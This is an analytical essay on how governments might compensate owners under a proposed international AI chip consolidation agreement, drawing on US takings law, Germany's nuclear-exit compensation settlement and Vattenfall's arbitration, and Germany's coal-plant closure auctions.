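A wartime case comes closest to chip consolidation. In October 1942 the War Production Board ordered nonessential gold mines to close within 60 days, hoping to free machinery and miners for copper and other metals needed for the war. Small mines were exempt. The board soon required owners to submit an inventory of their equipment and to get permission before selling certain types. The draft AI agreement similarly has a deadline, a size threshold, a register and approval for transfers. The mine owners sued for compensation, and the government estimated that losing could cost it $30 million to $60 million. In *Central Eureka* (1958), the US Supreme Court held that there had been no taking, because the government had not occupied or used the mines, taken possession of the equipment, or forced anyone to sell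 it. The Court considered the owners' losses incidental to a lawful regulation.

By contrast, the US Supreme Court found a taking when the government seized a coal mine in 1943 to avert a strike and ran it for a time. The US Court of Claims' *Central Eureka Mining Company v. United States*, the lower-court decision that the Supreme Court reversed in the gold-mine case, recounts a wartime order that froze silk in its owners' hands until the government could requisition it. That order was also a taking. An order freezing chips in place would look more like the gold-mine order if it were meant to keep them from dangerous uses, and more like the silk order if it were meant to hold them until the government could collect them.

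### Monitoring chips where they stand

In Germany, a rule that left large data centers in place but barred them from large training runs would limit their use, so it would not be an expropriation. Whether the government owed compensation would depend on the burden and on what it had led owners to expect. Companies cannot count on favourable rules lasting forever. But if parliament passed a law inviting companies to build training clusters and reversed it before the next election, money spent in between could be a frustrated investment.

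The German court also remarked that formally introducing a bill can weaken owners' trust in the existing law. A government could cite this to justify a cut-off date, paying less or nothing for chips that owners bought after the consolidation bill reached parliament. Otherwise companies might keep buying chips, expecting compensation.

The gold-mine case would help an American government defend the same rule. Owners would keep their chips and could still earn money by running existing models, so the loss would not be total. But the gold-mine order was a wartime measure that lasted less than three years, while the draft agreement has no end date. A court might give more weight to the owner's loss under a permanent restriction. The case for payment would be strongest if inspectors could not verify what a cluster was doing and its owner had to switch it off indefinitely.

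Monitoring could also lead to narrower claims in the United States. In *Loretto* (1982), the Supreme Court found a taking where New York forced landlords to accept a cable company's permanent wires and boxes, no matter how little space they took up. Monitoring equipment that the government attaches to private servers might also be a taking, though the payment would probably be small.

Trade secrets could be worth much more. For training runs that need approval, Scher and colleagues would require developers to disclose all their training code and data to the agreement's technical body, with American and Chinese inspectors on site. Musser notes that the Supreme Court has treated trade secrets as property since 1984, and AI companies already make this argument. In December 2025, xAI sued California over a law requiring developers to publish information about their training data. In March 2026,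 a federal court refused to block the law because xAI had not shown that the disclosures threatened any secret, and xAI appealed. The draft agreement would require much more detailed disclosure, but to inspectors bound by confidentiality rules rather than to the public.

### Moving chips while owners keep title

If the laboratory with 64 H100s had to move its chips to a secure site, German law would probably treat this as another limit on use, because the laboratory would still own the chips and nobody else would benefit from them. Since the German court prefers transition periods to payment, a government could first offer a later deadline, then pay any owners for whom that was still too harsh.

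It would also need a reason for treating small owners worse than large ones. One plausible reason is that inspectors cannot watch thousands of scattered clusters. After Krümmel, however, a German court might ask why a particular laboratory had to move if it could show that inspectors could monitor it properly where it was.

Relocation is riskier for the government under American law. In the gold-mine case, the Supreme Court stressed that the government had not taken physical possession. If the government moved chips into its own facility, it would be taking possession, and the owner would have a good argument that this was a physical taking, even with remote access. The government could reduce this risk by letting owners choose among approved private data centers, so that the chips stayed in private buildings under contracts the owners had signed. If a court still found a taking, the owner's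 title and remote access would reduce the compensation.

### Buying or destroying chips

Voluntary sales by owners would not raise the constitutional question. A compulsory purchase would require payment in both Germany and the United States. In Germany, it would be an expropriation, and the law ordering it would have to set out the compensation. In the United States, *Horne* would apply because chips are movable property, like the raisins in that case.

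Compulsory destruction is less clear. The draft agreement mainly provides for destroying broken or surplus chips, but under its withdrawal clause, a country that leaves would have to send its covered clusters abroad, to a place the coalition's council approves, or make them permanently inoperable. Private owners could then lose working chips because their own government decided to leave. Scher and colleagues do not say who would compensate these owners.

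A German law ordering owners to destroy their chips would take away their property without anyone acquiring it. Under the 2016 ruling, that would not be expropriation, but the burden would be so severe that parliament would probably have to pay something. Destroying a chip might therefore cost the government less than taking it for use. In the United States, the government would owe compensation under *Horne* if it took title to the chips and then shredded them. If it instead ordered the owner to shred them, it could try to rely on the emergency exception that Musser describes, under which some takings need no payment, but the owner would reply that the order left nothing of value.

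A court could strike down the whole scheme if the law left out compensation. The German court kept the closing dates in force while parliament wrote the missing provisions, but American courts may not do the same. Musser recounts how a federal appeals court struck down an entire Massachusetts law on disclosing tobacco ingredients, which gave companies no way to claim compensation. In the 1984 trade-secrets case, by contrast, the Supreme Court accepted a system that sent pesticide companies to arbitration first. A similar procedure for chip owners would let consolidation go ahead within the 120 days while arbitrators decided what each owner was owed.

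## How the price of the nuclear exit was settled, 2018 to 2021

In 2016 the Constitutional Court told parliament to make up for the electricity volumes that RWE and Vattenfall could no longer use, but it did not set an amount. Parliament's first compensation law, in 2018, set no amount either and never took effect. The second, in 2021, was based on a contract in which the federal government promised four companies about €2.43 billion and the companies gave up their claims.

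### A law without a price

The 2018 amendment gave the licence holders of Brunsbüttel, Krümmel and Mülheim-Kärlich a right to "adequate" compensation for any 2002 volume that they had neither generated nor transferred by the end of 2022. The Bundesregierung's *Referentenentwurf für ein Achtzehntes Gesetz zur Änderung des Atomgesetzes* (2021), an early draft of the law that replaced it, describes two conditions:

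- The owner had to prove that it had seriously tried, until the end of 2022, to sell the volume to another company on adequate terms.
- The state would pay for only two-thirds of the unsold volume at Brunsbüttel and half of it at Krümmel. These were Vattenfall's shares in the two plants. E.ON owned the rest, and the court had found that E.ON needed no compensation.

The amendment did not define adequate terms or set a price per megawatt-hour. According to Clean Energy Wire's *Court forces Germany to revisit phase-out compensation for nuclear operators*, the expected total was about €1 billion, but the environment ministry said it could not work out the final sums until 2023.

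The duty to sell was meant to save public money, since the state would not have to pay for any volume that a competitor bought. But E.ON was practically the only buyer, and it knew that Vattenfall had to sell. Suppose the volume was worth €30 per megawatt-hour and E.ON offered €12. If Vattenfall refused, the state might pay it the full €30, or an official might decide years later that €12 had been adequate, and Vattenfall would get nothing. If Vattenfall put the chance of getting nothing at two-thirds, it would expect only €10 from refusing, so it would take the €12.

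The two companies also disagreed about who owned Krümmel's remaining volume. E.ON's nuclear subsidiary, PreussenElektra, sued for 44.12 TWh, half of what the reactor had left in 2011, either for free or, failing that, at €8.16 per megawatt-hour. In 2019 the companies agreed on a price of €27.83 per megawatt-hour while the lawsuit continued. Vattenfall's comments on the later bill, *Referentenentwurf eines Achtzehnten Gesetzes zur Änderung des Atomgesetzes* (2021), describe this price as far below full value and attribute it to E.ON's buying power and the duty to sell.

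### Why the 2018 amendment never took effect

Under EU law, the European Commission has to approve state aid, meaning public money that favours particular firms. The 2018 amendment was therefore to take effect on the day the Commission approved it or issued a binding statement that approval was unnecessary. Germany discussed the draft informally with the Commission's competition department but never formally submitted the law. The department wrote on 4 July 2018 that it assumed a formal application was unnecessary, and the environment ministry then announced that the law was in force.

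Vattenfall and the two plant companies went back to the Constitutional Court. In its *Order of the First Senate of 29 September 2020* (2020), the court held that the letter was an informal assessment and not binding. The EU's General Court had already reached the same conclusion in July 2019, in another case that Vattenfall brought. Neither condition had been met, so the amendment, including its separate rules on frustrated investments, had never entered into force. The government could have avoided this by submitting the law formally, or parliament by changing the condition.

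The court also said that putting the same text into force properly would not be enough. The Federal Constitutional Court's press release on the order, *The Sixteenth Amendment of 10 July 2018 to the Atomic Energy Act* (2020), explains that the state may refuse to pay an owner who has turned down a reasonable private sale. But the owner has to know at the time which terms it must accept. The 2018 rules made Vattenfall choose between a possibly inadequate price and the risk of getting nothing.

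Another problem was that the limits of two-thirds and one-half could reduce Vattenfall's payment twice. If Krümmel could not sell 100 megawatt-hours, the law would count 50 of them and pay the company that held Krümmel's licence. Vattenfall owned only half of that company, so it might have to share the money with E.ON and keep the payment for 25, although the court had attributed 50 to Vattenfall. The judges objected that the law was too vague to rule this out, and that parliament could not leave such a question to companies with opposing interests. They did not decide whether the double reduction would happen.

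Nine years after parliament closed eight reactors, Germany still had no valid law on what it owed for them. Environment Minister Svenja Schulze called the matter a "marginal issue" and said, correctly as a matter of law, that it did not affect the exit in 2022.

### Vattenfall's two arbitrations

Vattenfall could also put pressure on the German government through arbitration. The Energy Charter Treaty allows investors from one member country to take another member's government to arbitration, and Vattenfall is a foreign investor in Germany because it belongs to the Swedish state. RWE, E.ON and EnBW are German companies, so they did not have this option.

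Vattenfall had used the treaty against Germany once before. In 2009 it claimed about €1.4 billion over strict limits on cooling water at Moorburg, a coal plant it was building in Hamburg and was later paid to close. The parties settled after Hamburg eased the limits.

The nuclear case, *Vattenfall v. Germany* (ICSID ARB/12/12), began in May 2012 at the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes, a World Bank body in Washington. Vattenfall claimed €4.7 billion (Páez-Salgado, 2021, *A Battle on Two Fronts*). The company said it could not wait for Germany's Constitutional Court to rule, but the court ruled first, in December 2016. The arbitrators had held hearings on jurisdiction, the merits and the amount of compensation earlier that year, but still had not issued a final decision in 2021.

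The parties also disputed whether the arbitrators could hear the case. In March 2018 the EU's Court of Justice held in *Achmea* that an arbitration clause in a treaty between two EU countries was incompatible with EU law. The court reasoned that such tribunals may have to interpret EU law but cannot refer questions about it to the Court of Justice, as national courts can. Germany argued that the ruling also barred a Swedish company's claim under the Energy Charter Treaty. The arbitrators rejected this objection in August 2018, but Germany maintained it.

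The parties also disagreed about how to measure the loss. Páez-Salgado reports that at a hearing in November 2020, Germany accused Vattenfall of inflating its claim by using forecast electricity prices. Germany also pointed out that the constitutional case concerned particular plants, while the arbitration concerned Vattenfall's investment in a whole energy company. Vattenfall replied that the court's new order showed why it had needed the arbitration, since Germany had still paid nothing.

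Germany had spent €25.5 million on the case by the end of April 2021, according to the Bundesumweltministerium's *Bericht des BMU zu TOP 14 der 109. Sitzung des Ausschusses* (2021), a report to the Bundestag's environment committee. That included €10.7 million for lawyers and €8.8 million for forensic accountants. By contrast, the government estimated in its draft law on the 2021 settlement that three negotiating sessions of about five hours each cost both sides together about €74,000 in staff time.

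### What each company received

The negotiators agreed on a fixed price of €33.22 per megawatt-hour, before tax, for a fixed quantity of electricity. As the court had required in 2016, that quantity was the amount RWE and Vattenfall could not generate in reactors they wholly or partly owned.

RWE's compensation covered 25.90 TWh of Mülheim-Kärlich's volume, worth €860 million. The court had forecast a surplus of 36 to 42 TWh, so RWE's claim had shrunk during the dispute.

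Vattenfall's share took more steps to calculate. Vattenfall sets them out for Krümmel:

1. Krümmel had 88.25 TWh left when the 2011 law took effect. Half of this, 44.12 TWh, belonged to Vattenfall's share.
2. Vattenfall also owned 20% of the Brokdorf reactor, where it could still use 3.10 TWh. That left 41.02 TWh.
3. E.ON agreed to buy 13.00 TWh of this for its own reactors, which left 28.02 TWh that nobody was expected to use.

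Brunsbüttel added another 7.33 TWh. E.ON would not pay more than €13.92 per megawatt-hour for the 13.00 TWh, and Vattenfall would not accept less. The government therefore added €19.30 per megawatt-hour, which brought Vattenfall up to the €33.22 it received for the rest. E.ON's purchase saved the government €181 million, because the government would otherwise have paid the full price for the 13.00 TWh too.

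| Company | Payment for | Volume (TWh) | Federal payment per MWh | Amount (€ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RWE | Mülheim-Kärlich volume | 25.90 | €33.22 | 860.4 |
| Vattenfall | Brunsbüttel volume | 7.33 | €33.22 | 243.6 |
| Vattenfall | Krümmel volume, unsold | 28.02 | €33.22 | 930.9 |
| Vattenfall | Krümmel volume, sold to E.ON | 13.00 | €19.30 | 250.9 |
| EnBW | Frustrated investments | – | – | 80.0 |
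| E.ON | Frustrated investments | – | – | 42.5 |
| RWE | Frustrated investments | – | – | 20.0 |
| Total | | | | 2,428.3 |

Vattenfall's three payments add up to €1,425 million, or €1,606 million with the money from E.ON. The Bundesumweltministerium's *Wesentliche Ergebnisse der Gespräche mit den EVU*, a short summary of the deal, gives the unused volume of Brunsbüttel and Krümmel as 35.30 TWh. The exact figure is closer to 35.36 TWh, and using 35.30 makes the payments almost €2 million too low. EnBW also got an option to buy up to 2 TWh of Krümmel's volume from the government at €13.92 per MWh, which could have reduced the federal bill by another €28 million.

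The contract settled the ownership dispute by treating the volumes of the two joint plants as divided between Vattenfall and E.ON from August 2011. E.ON could use its share for free. The Krümmel company had to refund, without interest, the payments it had received for 39 TWh transferred to E.ON's reactors since July 2019.

### What the companies gave up

The companies had to end every case connected with the 2011 and 2018 laws. Besides the arbitration, these included two lawsuits against the government in a higher administrative court, E.ON's suit against Vattenfall in Hamburg, a dispute over access to government files and a complaint to the European Commission. Each side paid its own legal costs, except where a court had already ruled on them.

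The Bundesumweltministerium's *Öffentlich-rechtlicher Vertrag* (2021), the contract itself, also made it hard to reopen the dispute. The companies waived all claims arising from the two laws, known or unknown, under German, EU and international law. They promised not to challenge the new law or help anyone else do so. A company would be paid only after taking the steps to end its own cases. If it later started an investment arbitration over the settlement, it would have to repay everything with interest. The quantities were final, so a company that failed to generate its remaining volume in time could not ask for more.

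The two sides recorded that they disagreed about whether arbitration between EU countries was legal. The companies gave up their right to arbitration without conceding that Germany was correct. They suspended the ICSID case on 11 March 2021, two weeks before signing the contract, and ended it in November, shortly after the new law took effect.

### Where €33.22 came from

The price was meant to equal the profit that RWE and Vattenfall would have made by generating the electricity themselves. According to the Bundesumweltministerium, the calculation started from market prices, assuming that a plant owner sells part of its output in advance and part on the day. It subtracted the costs of an actual nuclear plant and converted the yearly cash surpluses into a present value. This came to €23.25 after tax. At a tax rate of 30%, a company has to receive about €33.22 to keep €23.25.

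The price depended a good deal on the choice of years. The government's bill, *Entwurf eines Achtzehnten Gesetzes zur Änderung des Atomgesetzes* (2021), based it on the electricity market from 2019 onward, to treat RWE and Vattenfall like the competitors who could still use their volumes in those years. The accounting firm Warth & Klein Grant Thornton checked the method for the government and found the result appropriate. The government listed the inputs to the calculation but did not publish the electricity price or the costs it used.

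Vattenfall called the outcome conservative but acceptable. Its main complaint, that the price included no interest for the years since 2011, is only partly convincing. If the lost sales would have taken place between 2019 and 2022, as the calculation assumed, Vattenfall had not been waiting for the profit since 2011. But Krümmel could have been running and earning money throughout the 2010s, in which case the delay did cost its owners something.

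The total was about an eighth of the roughly €19 billion that the companies had reportedly wanted before the 2016 ruling. That comparison makes the outcome look too favourable to the government, because the court had since rejected the largest part of the companies' case, the volumes from the 2010 extension. A better comparison is with what the government itself expected. In 2018 it expected to pay less than €1 billion for unused volumes, but it ended up paying €2.29 billion.

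### Did the government pay too much?

While parliament was considering the bill, Irrek, an energy economist at Hochschule Ruhr West, made his own estimate from public data in *Zur Höhe der Ausgleichszahlung für nicht mehr verstrombare Strommengen* (2021). He took an average electricity price of €43.11 per megawatt-hour for August 2011 to December 2022, using market prices up to May 2021 and futures after that. Subtracting cash costs of €27.52, which he estimated from the accounts of the Brokdorf reactor, left a surplus of €15.59 before tax, less than half of what the government was offering. Counting only the costs that rise with output, he got between €13.73 and €24.47, depending on which costs he included.

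Irrek acknowledges that his estimate is rough. He had no access to the companies' internal accounts, relied on a single plant, and used simple averages without discounting. The long period he used includes years of low electricity prices that the government left out. Still, the gap is hard to explain. Even with the lowest cost in his estimate, €18.64, a profit of €33.22 would require an electricity price of about €52, about €9 above his average. The government may have had good reasons for assuming such a high margin, but outsiders could not check them.

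The 2019 price of €27.83 per megawatt-hour overstates E.ON's net cost, because E.ON owned half of the company it was buying from and half the money would normally come back to it. After that, it paid about €13.92, the same price it agreed to in 2021, when all the money went to Vattenfall. Both deals therefore suggest that E.ON would pay about €14 for the right to generate another megawatt-hour. That is close to Irrek's estimate and supports the government less than €27.83 would, although a buyer with hardly any competitors will usually pay less than the full value.

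Some Greens objected to paying for these plants at all. Sylvia Kotting-Uhl, the Green chair of the environment committee, called Vattenfall's claim "impertinent" in 2020 because safety problems had kept both of its reactors offline for years before they closed. Irrek made a similar point about Mülheim-Kärlich, which had not operated since 1988. Both were in effect objections to the 2016 ruling, which protected the volumes whether or not the reactors were running.

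The committee also asked the Bundesumweltministerium whether it had considered paragraph 404, under which compensation could be less than full value. The ministry replied that the court had given no method for calculating a lower figure. It added that the court had objected to the unequal treatment of the companies, and that only a payment equal to what E.ON and EnBW could earn would remove that inequality. For frustrated investments, where equality was not at issue, the government paid €142.5 million, about half of the €280 million that companies had applied for.

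The government had another reason to insist that it was paying no more than the constitution required. The Commission had agreed that the settlement would not need formal state aid approval if it followed the court's instructions and went no further. Admitting that it was paying more would have revived the state aid problem that caused the 2018 law to fail, so the bill's statement that there was no overcompensation is weak evidence on its own.

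In hindsight the price could even look low, because electricity became several times more expensive in late 2021 and 2022.

 Nobody could have counted on that in March 2021, however, and on the evidence available then, the price looks generous.

### Whether the arbitration raised the price

The ministry told the committee that the arbitration had no influence on the amount. RWE had no arbitration claim and received the same €33.22 as Vattenfall, but this is only limited support for the ministry's account because the court had demanded equal treatment. If the threat of an award raised the price for Vattenfall, the government would have had to raise it for RWE as well.

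The government had a reason to pay extra. At the 2019 price of €27.83, its bill for the unused volumes would have been about €400 million lower. But if Vattenfall had won its whole claim of €4.7 billion, Germany would have owed the company about €3.3 billion more than the company received in the settlement. If the government saw a one-in-eight chance of this, that alone could have justified the extra €400 million.

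At least part of the increase has a simpler explanation. The 2020 order had made the 2019 price unusable as a benchmark, because Vattenfall had agreed to it under rules the court considered unreasonable. The government also wrote in its bill that any solution without the companies' consent would probably lead to years of further lawsuits in German courts, so it would have wanted a settlement even without the arbitration.

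Vattenfall had reasons to settle too. On 4 March 2021 the arbitrators ordered it to hand over documents, and the contract excused it from doing so unless the case resumed. It also faced the risk that the EU's Court of Justice would extend *Achmea* to the Energy Charter Treaty, which would make an award harder to enforce within the EU. The court did so in September 2021, after the parties had signed the contract. The arbitration probably made the government keener to settle, but nothing published shows how much it added to the price, if anything.

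### Setting the formula before the closing date

Germany closed Krümmel and Brunsbüttel in 2011 and agreed on compensation for them ten years later. A similar delay would be worse for chip owners, whose hardware may be worth little after five years. For the laboratory with 64 H100s, $1.3 million paid ten years late without interest would be worth about $800,000 at a discount rate of 5%. A small laboratory might not survive the wait, and owners who expect a long delay have more reason to hide their chips.

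A consolidation law should therefore contain the compensation formula from the start, including which period's rental prices count, which costs to subtract, and whether owners receive interest. The reference period should end before the agreement is announced, because the announcement will change what chips are worth. The government should also publish the numbers it puts into the formula. Germany did not, so it could answer Irrek's criticism only with an auditor's opinion.

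A government can fix the compensation formula early and settle the total later. If Germany had paid RWE in 2011 for the 36 to 42 TWh that the court later forecast, at the eventual price, it would have overpaid by roughly €340 million to €530 million. A register of chips would show the quantity on the first day, but nobody would yet know how much the chips would earn from the remaining legal uses. A government could pay part of the compensation at once and adjust the rest after a year or two, using a published index of rental prices.

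The law should also specify who gets the money when several parties have an interest in the same chips. Krümmel had only two owners, and they still spent years in court over its volume. A cluster of chips may involve an operator, a leasing company and a lender with a claim on the hardware.

The top-up in Germany's 2021 contract is a better model for chips than the country's 2018 requirement that owners look for a private buyer first. If owners had to find their own buyer and only a few monitored data centers could lawfully buy the chips, those data centers would have the same power over sellers that E.ON had. With a top-up, if the law guaranteed a laboratory the $1.2 million book value of its chips and a monitored site offered $400,000, the laboratory would sell and the government would add $800,000. But the laboratory would have no reason to bargain, because it would get $1.2 million whatever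 the buyer paid. The government should therefore run the sale itself, for instance by auctioning the chips among approved sites.

Payment could also depend on a waiver like the one in the German contract, so that owners who took the money could not sue for more. An investment treaty may still let foreign owners bring a second case outside the national courts. Countries joining an AI agreement could settle this among themselves by stating in its text whether such treaties apply to consolidation. Germany instead spent years making a general argument from EU law, which did not persuade the arbitrators.

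## Auctions that paid hard-coal plants to close

Germany closed hard-coal plants through reverse auctions, in which sellers compete to accept the lowest payment. It asked owners how much they wanted for closing and accepted the offers that ranked best, instead of calculating each owner's loss as it did for the unused nuclear volumes. The Bundesnetzagentur, the federal agency that regulates electricity networks, ran seven rounds between September 2020 and August 2023. In those rounds, the owners of 41 plants with about 10.7 gigawatts (GW) of capacity agreed to stop burning coal, according to the agency's *Results of final coal phase-out tendering process* (2023).

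The main argument for an auction is that only the owner knows what a plant is worth. *The Economics of Coal Phaseouts* (Srivastav and Zaehringer, 2024) points out that the value depends on the plant's location, its efficiency and the competition it faces. In a one-to-one negotiation, the owner has a strong incentive to exaggerate this value, and the government has little information to check the claim against. In an auction, an owner who exaggerates too much may lose to another bidder and receive no compensation.

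### How a round worked

The coal law of July 2020 requires coal power to end by 2038. The auctions were open to hard-coal plants and to plants of up to 150 megawatts (MW) that burn lignite, a soft brown coal, according to the Bundesnetzagentur's *End of coal power as part of the energy transition* (2021). The government negotiated separately with the owners of larger lignite plants.

Scott, Ngo Thuy and colleagues (2022), in *Coal Phase-Out in Germany*, a study by the think tank Agora Energiewende and the consultancy Aurora Energy Research, describe the procedure:

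1. The agency announced how much capacity it wanted to close. The law fixed this figure for the first two rounds. Later it was roughly the gap between the capacity still running and the law's target, plus 1 GW to make up for Datteln 4, a new coal plant that had opened in 2020.
2. Owners submitted sealed bids in euros per MW, along with verified records of their carbon dioxide emissions over the past three years.
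3. If there were more offers than the agency needed, it divided each bid by the plant's average yearly emissions per MW. It then accepted bids in ascending order until it had reached the volume.
4. Each winner received what it had asked for, a rule called pay-as-bid, up to a cap that fell from €165,000 per MW in the first round to €89,000 in the last.

The third step could rank an expensive bid ahead of a cheap one. Suppose a modern plant runs 5,000 hours a year and emits 0.75 tonnes per megawatt-hour, or 3,750 tonnes a year for each MW. An old plant emits more per megawatt-hour, 0.95 tonnes, but runs only 1,500 hours, so it emits 1,425 tonnes a year for each MW. If the bids are €60,000 per MW for the modern plant and €30,000 for the old one, their scores are €16 and €21 per yearly tonne, and the modern plant wins even though its bid is twice as high.

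The agency also had to protect the electricity grid in southern Germany, which has much of the country's industry but too few power lines from the north. It excluded southern plants from the first round. From the second round on, it added a surcharge to the bids of plants that the grid operators considered essential. The surcharge affected only how bids were ranked (Bundesnetzagentur, *Results of second coal phase-out tendering process*, 2021). In the second round, the surcharge was €118,898 per MW, and no plant subject to it won. An essential plant that asked for €50,000 per MW would have been ranked as if it had asked for €168,898, but would have received €50,000 per MW if it had won.

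Winners had to stop burning coal, but they could keep the site and convert the plant to gas or biomass. The Bundesnetzagentur announced the first winners on 1 December 2020, and from 1 January 2021 their plants could no longer sell coal power on the market (*Results of first tendering process to reduce the production of electricity*, 2020). They could still meet existing contracts for about another six months. Winners of the last round had two and a half years instead of one month. If the grid operators needed a winning plant, the agency could keep it in reserve for emergencies.

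### The seven rounds

The fourth-round figures below come from Clean Energy Wire's *Germany chooses three more coal plants to go offline by 2023*. The fifth-round figures come from Enerdata, an energy data company, and the sixth-round figures come from Enerdata's *Germany awards contract for the closure of Onyx's Zolling coal plant* and TXF's *Germany holds sixth coal-exit tender* (2022). The rest come from the Bundesnetzagentur, except for some of the caps, which Scott and colleagues list.

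| Round | Sought (MW) | Awarded (MW) | Winning bids (€ per MW) | Average (€ per MW) | Cap (€ per MW) | Enough bids? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (September 2020) | 4,000 | 4,788 | 6,047–150,000 | 66,259 | 165,000 | Yes |
| 2 (January 2021) | 1,500 | 1,514 | 0–59,000 | – | 155,000 | Yes |
| 3 (April 2021) | 2,481 | 2,133 | 0–155,000 | 102,799 | 155,000 | No |
| 4 (October 2021) | 433 | 532 | 75,000–116,000 | – | 116,000 | Yes |
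| 5 (March 2022) | 1,223 | 1,016 | 0–107,000 | about 45,000 | 107,000 | No |
| 6 (2022) | 698 | 472 | 98,000 | 98,000 | 98,000 | No |
| 7 (2023) | 542 | about 280 | 45,000–85,200 | – | 89,000 | No |

The first round cost about €317 million. The first five together cost around €700 million, and the winning bids in the last two imply another €60 million to €70 million. The average over all seven rounds is roughly €71,000 per MW.

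The agency could not accept part of a plant, so it often bought more capacity than it had planned. In the first round, it was 6 MW short of its target when it reached the bid for Ibbenbüren, a 794 MW plant owned by RWE, and it had to accept the whole plant. RWE received €216 million for Ibbenbüren and another plant, Westfalen. No winner asked for more than €150,000 per MW, so Ibbenbüren must have accounted for over €100 million of that.

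### Why the price moved

A hypothetical example shows how much an auction's outcome depends on the number of bidders. The state wants to close 300 MW, and five owners each have a 100 MW plant with the same emissions. Bids are capped at €150,000 per MW.

| Owner | Loss from closing (€ per MW) | Bid against four rivals | Bid if D and E stay away |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20,000 | just under 70,000 | 150,000 |
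| B | 30,000 | just under 70,000 | 150,000 |
| C | 50,000 | just under 70,000 | 150,000 |
| D | 70,000 | 70,000 (loses) | – |
| E | 90,000 | 90,000 (loses) | – |
| Total paid | | about €21 million | €45 million |

A, B and C would lose only €10 million by closing. With five bidders they have to stay below D, and if they can guess D's loss accurately, they will bid just under it. But they can't be sure of it, and a cautious owner bids lower, so the state pays between €10 million and €21 million. Srivastav and Zaehringer say that an auction with enough competition can reveal the true cost of closure, but pay-as-bid weakens this effect, because a winner who bids its true cost makes no profit. Scott and colleagues therefore expect owners to estimate the highest bid that will win and ask for slightly less.

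If D and E stay away, no bidder can lose, and only the cap limits the price. Some German owners had a reason to stay away. More than half of the coal plants also supplied heat, and their owners could claim a fixed bonus for replacing them with, for instance, a gas plant. Taking the bonus ruled out bidding in the auction.

The threat of later closure without payment lowers the sum an owner will accept. Suppose C would earn €20,000 of its €50,000 before the state could close it without payment, and €30,000 afterwards. C can no longer count on the €30,000, so closing now costs it only €20,000. But C will still ask for €150,000 if it knows that the state has to accept every bid. The threat therefore works best alongside competition or a cap low enough to hold bids down.

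The German results mostly fit this pattern. In the first round, the average winning bid was 40% of the cap. In the second, no winner asked for more than €59,000. Scott and colleagues think bidders did not expect a third auction and bid low to make sure they got some compensation. The third round was unexpectedly large. It drew only eleven bids, all of which won, and the average was 55% higher than in the first round, according to the Bundesnetzagentur's *Results of third coal phase-out tendering process* (2021). Because every bid won, the surcharge on southern plants no longer made a difference, and four of them were among the winners.

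The fourth round probably had little competition, although the agency described it as oversubscribed. Two small industrial plants accounted for 22 MW of the 433 MW the agency wanted, and a single 510 MW plant covered the rest. The highest winning bid was at the cap.

The fifth round is harder to explain, because the average was only about €45,000 even though there were too few bids and every valid one won. Two large plants provided 952 of the 1,016 MW, so at least one of them must have asked for less than half the cap. Its owner presumably did not know that every valid bid would win. Losing was also riskier than in earlier rounds, because from this round on the state could make up a shortfall by closing the oldest plants without payment.

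Green Planet Energy's *Kosten für die Stilllegung von Kohlekraftwerken im Jahr 2021* (2023) reports bids of zero in three rounds. An owner who asks for no compensation probably planned to stop using coal anyway.

By 2022 the caps had become a problem. Parliament had set them in 2020, expecting coal plants to lose value each year. Then Russia cut gas supplies, electricity prices soared, and coal plants became much more profitable. Frontier Economics' *How (not) to auction the phase-out of coal* (2023), a critique from a consultancy where Zaehringer works, argues that owners either bid at the cap or did not bid, so the auctions no longer revealed which plants were cheapest to close. The government also let winners return to the market temporarily. By 9 January 2023, owners had announced that 12 units totaling 4,166 MW would return, about 40% of the capacity the state had bought.

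### Moorburg

The most surprising winner was Moorburg, Vattenfall's plant in Hamburg. Its two 800 MW units had opened in 2015, making it one of the youngest coal plants in Germany. Moorburg and Westfalen, which opened in 2014, made up about half of the winning capacity in the first round, while older and dirtier plants kept running.

As the example above suggests, the ranking helped Moorburg because new plants ran for more hours and so had higher emissions per MW of capacity. When they closed, older plants ran more to replace them, which cancelled part of the benefit. Srivastav and Zaehringer would instead have ranked plants by emissions per unit of electricity. That would have favoured the dirtiest plants, including ones that hardly ran and whose closure would save very little. Neither ranking measures what matters, which is how much total emissions fall once other plants have filled the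 gap.

Vattenfall received at most about €91 million for closing Moorburg, or €57,000 per MW, although the plant was only five years old. The agency does not publish exact bids, but RWE received €216 million, which left about €101 million for Moorburg and the other winners, each of which asked for at least €6,047 per MW. Elsewhere in the coal law, parliament used a benchmark of €1.5 million per MW to judge how much an owner had spent on modernising a plant. Scott and colleagues calculate that Vattenfall could have asked for significantly more and still won, so the ranking does not explain its low bid. They suggest that the company was keen to close the plant, perhaps because its owner, the Swedish state, wanted it to reduce its emissions.

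A negotiator working from construction costs would probably have offered Vattenfall far more than it received. RWE received about €139,000 per MW for its two plants in the same auction.

Closing modern plants first seems to have done limited damage. Silvana Tiedemann and Finn Müller-Hansen studied the first five rounds and found that the plants still in use became 2% more carbon-intensive, according to Hertie School's *Coal phase-out auctions have cost Germany only about 700 million euros* (2023). Frontier Economics, which had criticised the result of the first round, acknowledges that the pattern did not continue in later rounds.

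### Paying for closures that would have happened anyway

The more serious criticism is that the state paid for closures that would have happened anyway. Ember, a think tank that campaigns for clean power, makes this argument in *German State Awards €317 Million To Loss-Making Coal Plants*. It names two winning plants from the 1980s or earlier, Bremen-Hafen 6 and Duisburg Walsum 9, that had consistently lost money, and argues that such plants would have closed before 2030 for economic reasons. The price of a permit to emit a tonne of carbon dioxide in the EU had doubled from about €15 in mid-2018 to €30 by the first closure auction, and it passed €80 by early 2022.

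An auction tends to pick plants that were about to close anyway, because their owners have the least to lose and can bid the lowest. The rules of the first round made this worse. They gave owners only a month to stop selling power, so an owner could hardly take part unless it had already been planning to close. Competition keeps payments to these plants small but doesn't eliminate them. When bids are scarce, as in the third round, the owner of a plant at the end of its life can ask for as much as the owner of a profitable one.

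The prospect of payment may even have kept some plants open. Scott and colleagues put the fixed cost of running a coal plant at €30,000 to €50,000 per MW a year. An owner would normally close a plant that falls €20,000 per MW a year short of covering its costs. But waiting a year for a chance at the first round's average payment of €66,259 per MW would be worthwhile if the chance of winning were better than about 30%. Scott and colleagues think a few owners may have done this, but they consider it a high-risk strategy and doubt it was common.

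ClientEarth, an environmental law group, took the objection to the European Commission and asked for a formal investigation into whether the payments were necessary, proportionate and likely to change what owners did (ClientEarth, *The German coal exit law*, 2020). The Commission approved the auctions in November 2020 but required them to end earlier than planned (Wehrmann, *European Commission greenlights German hard coal exit tenders until 2026*, 2020).

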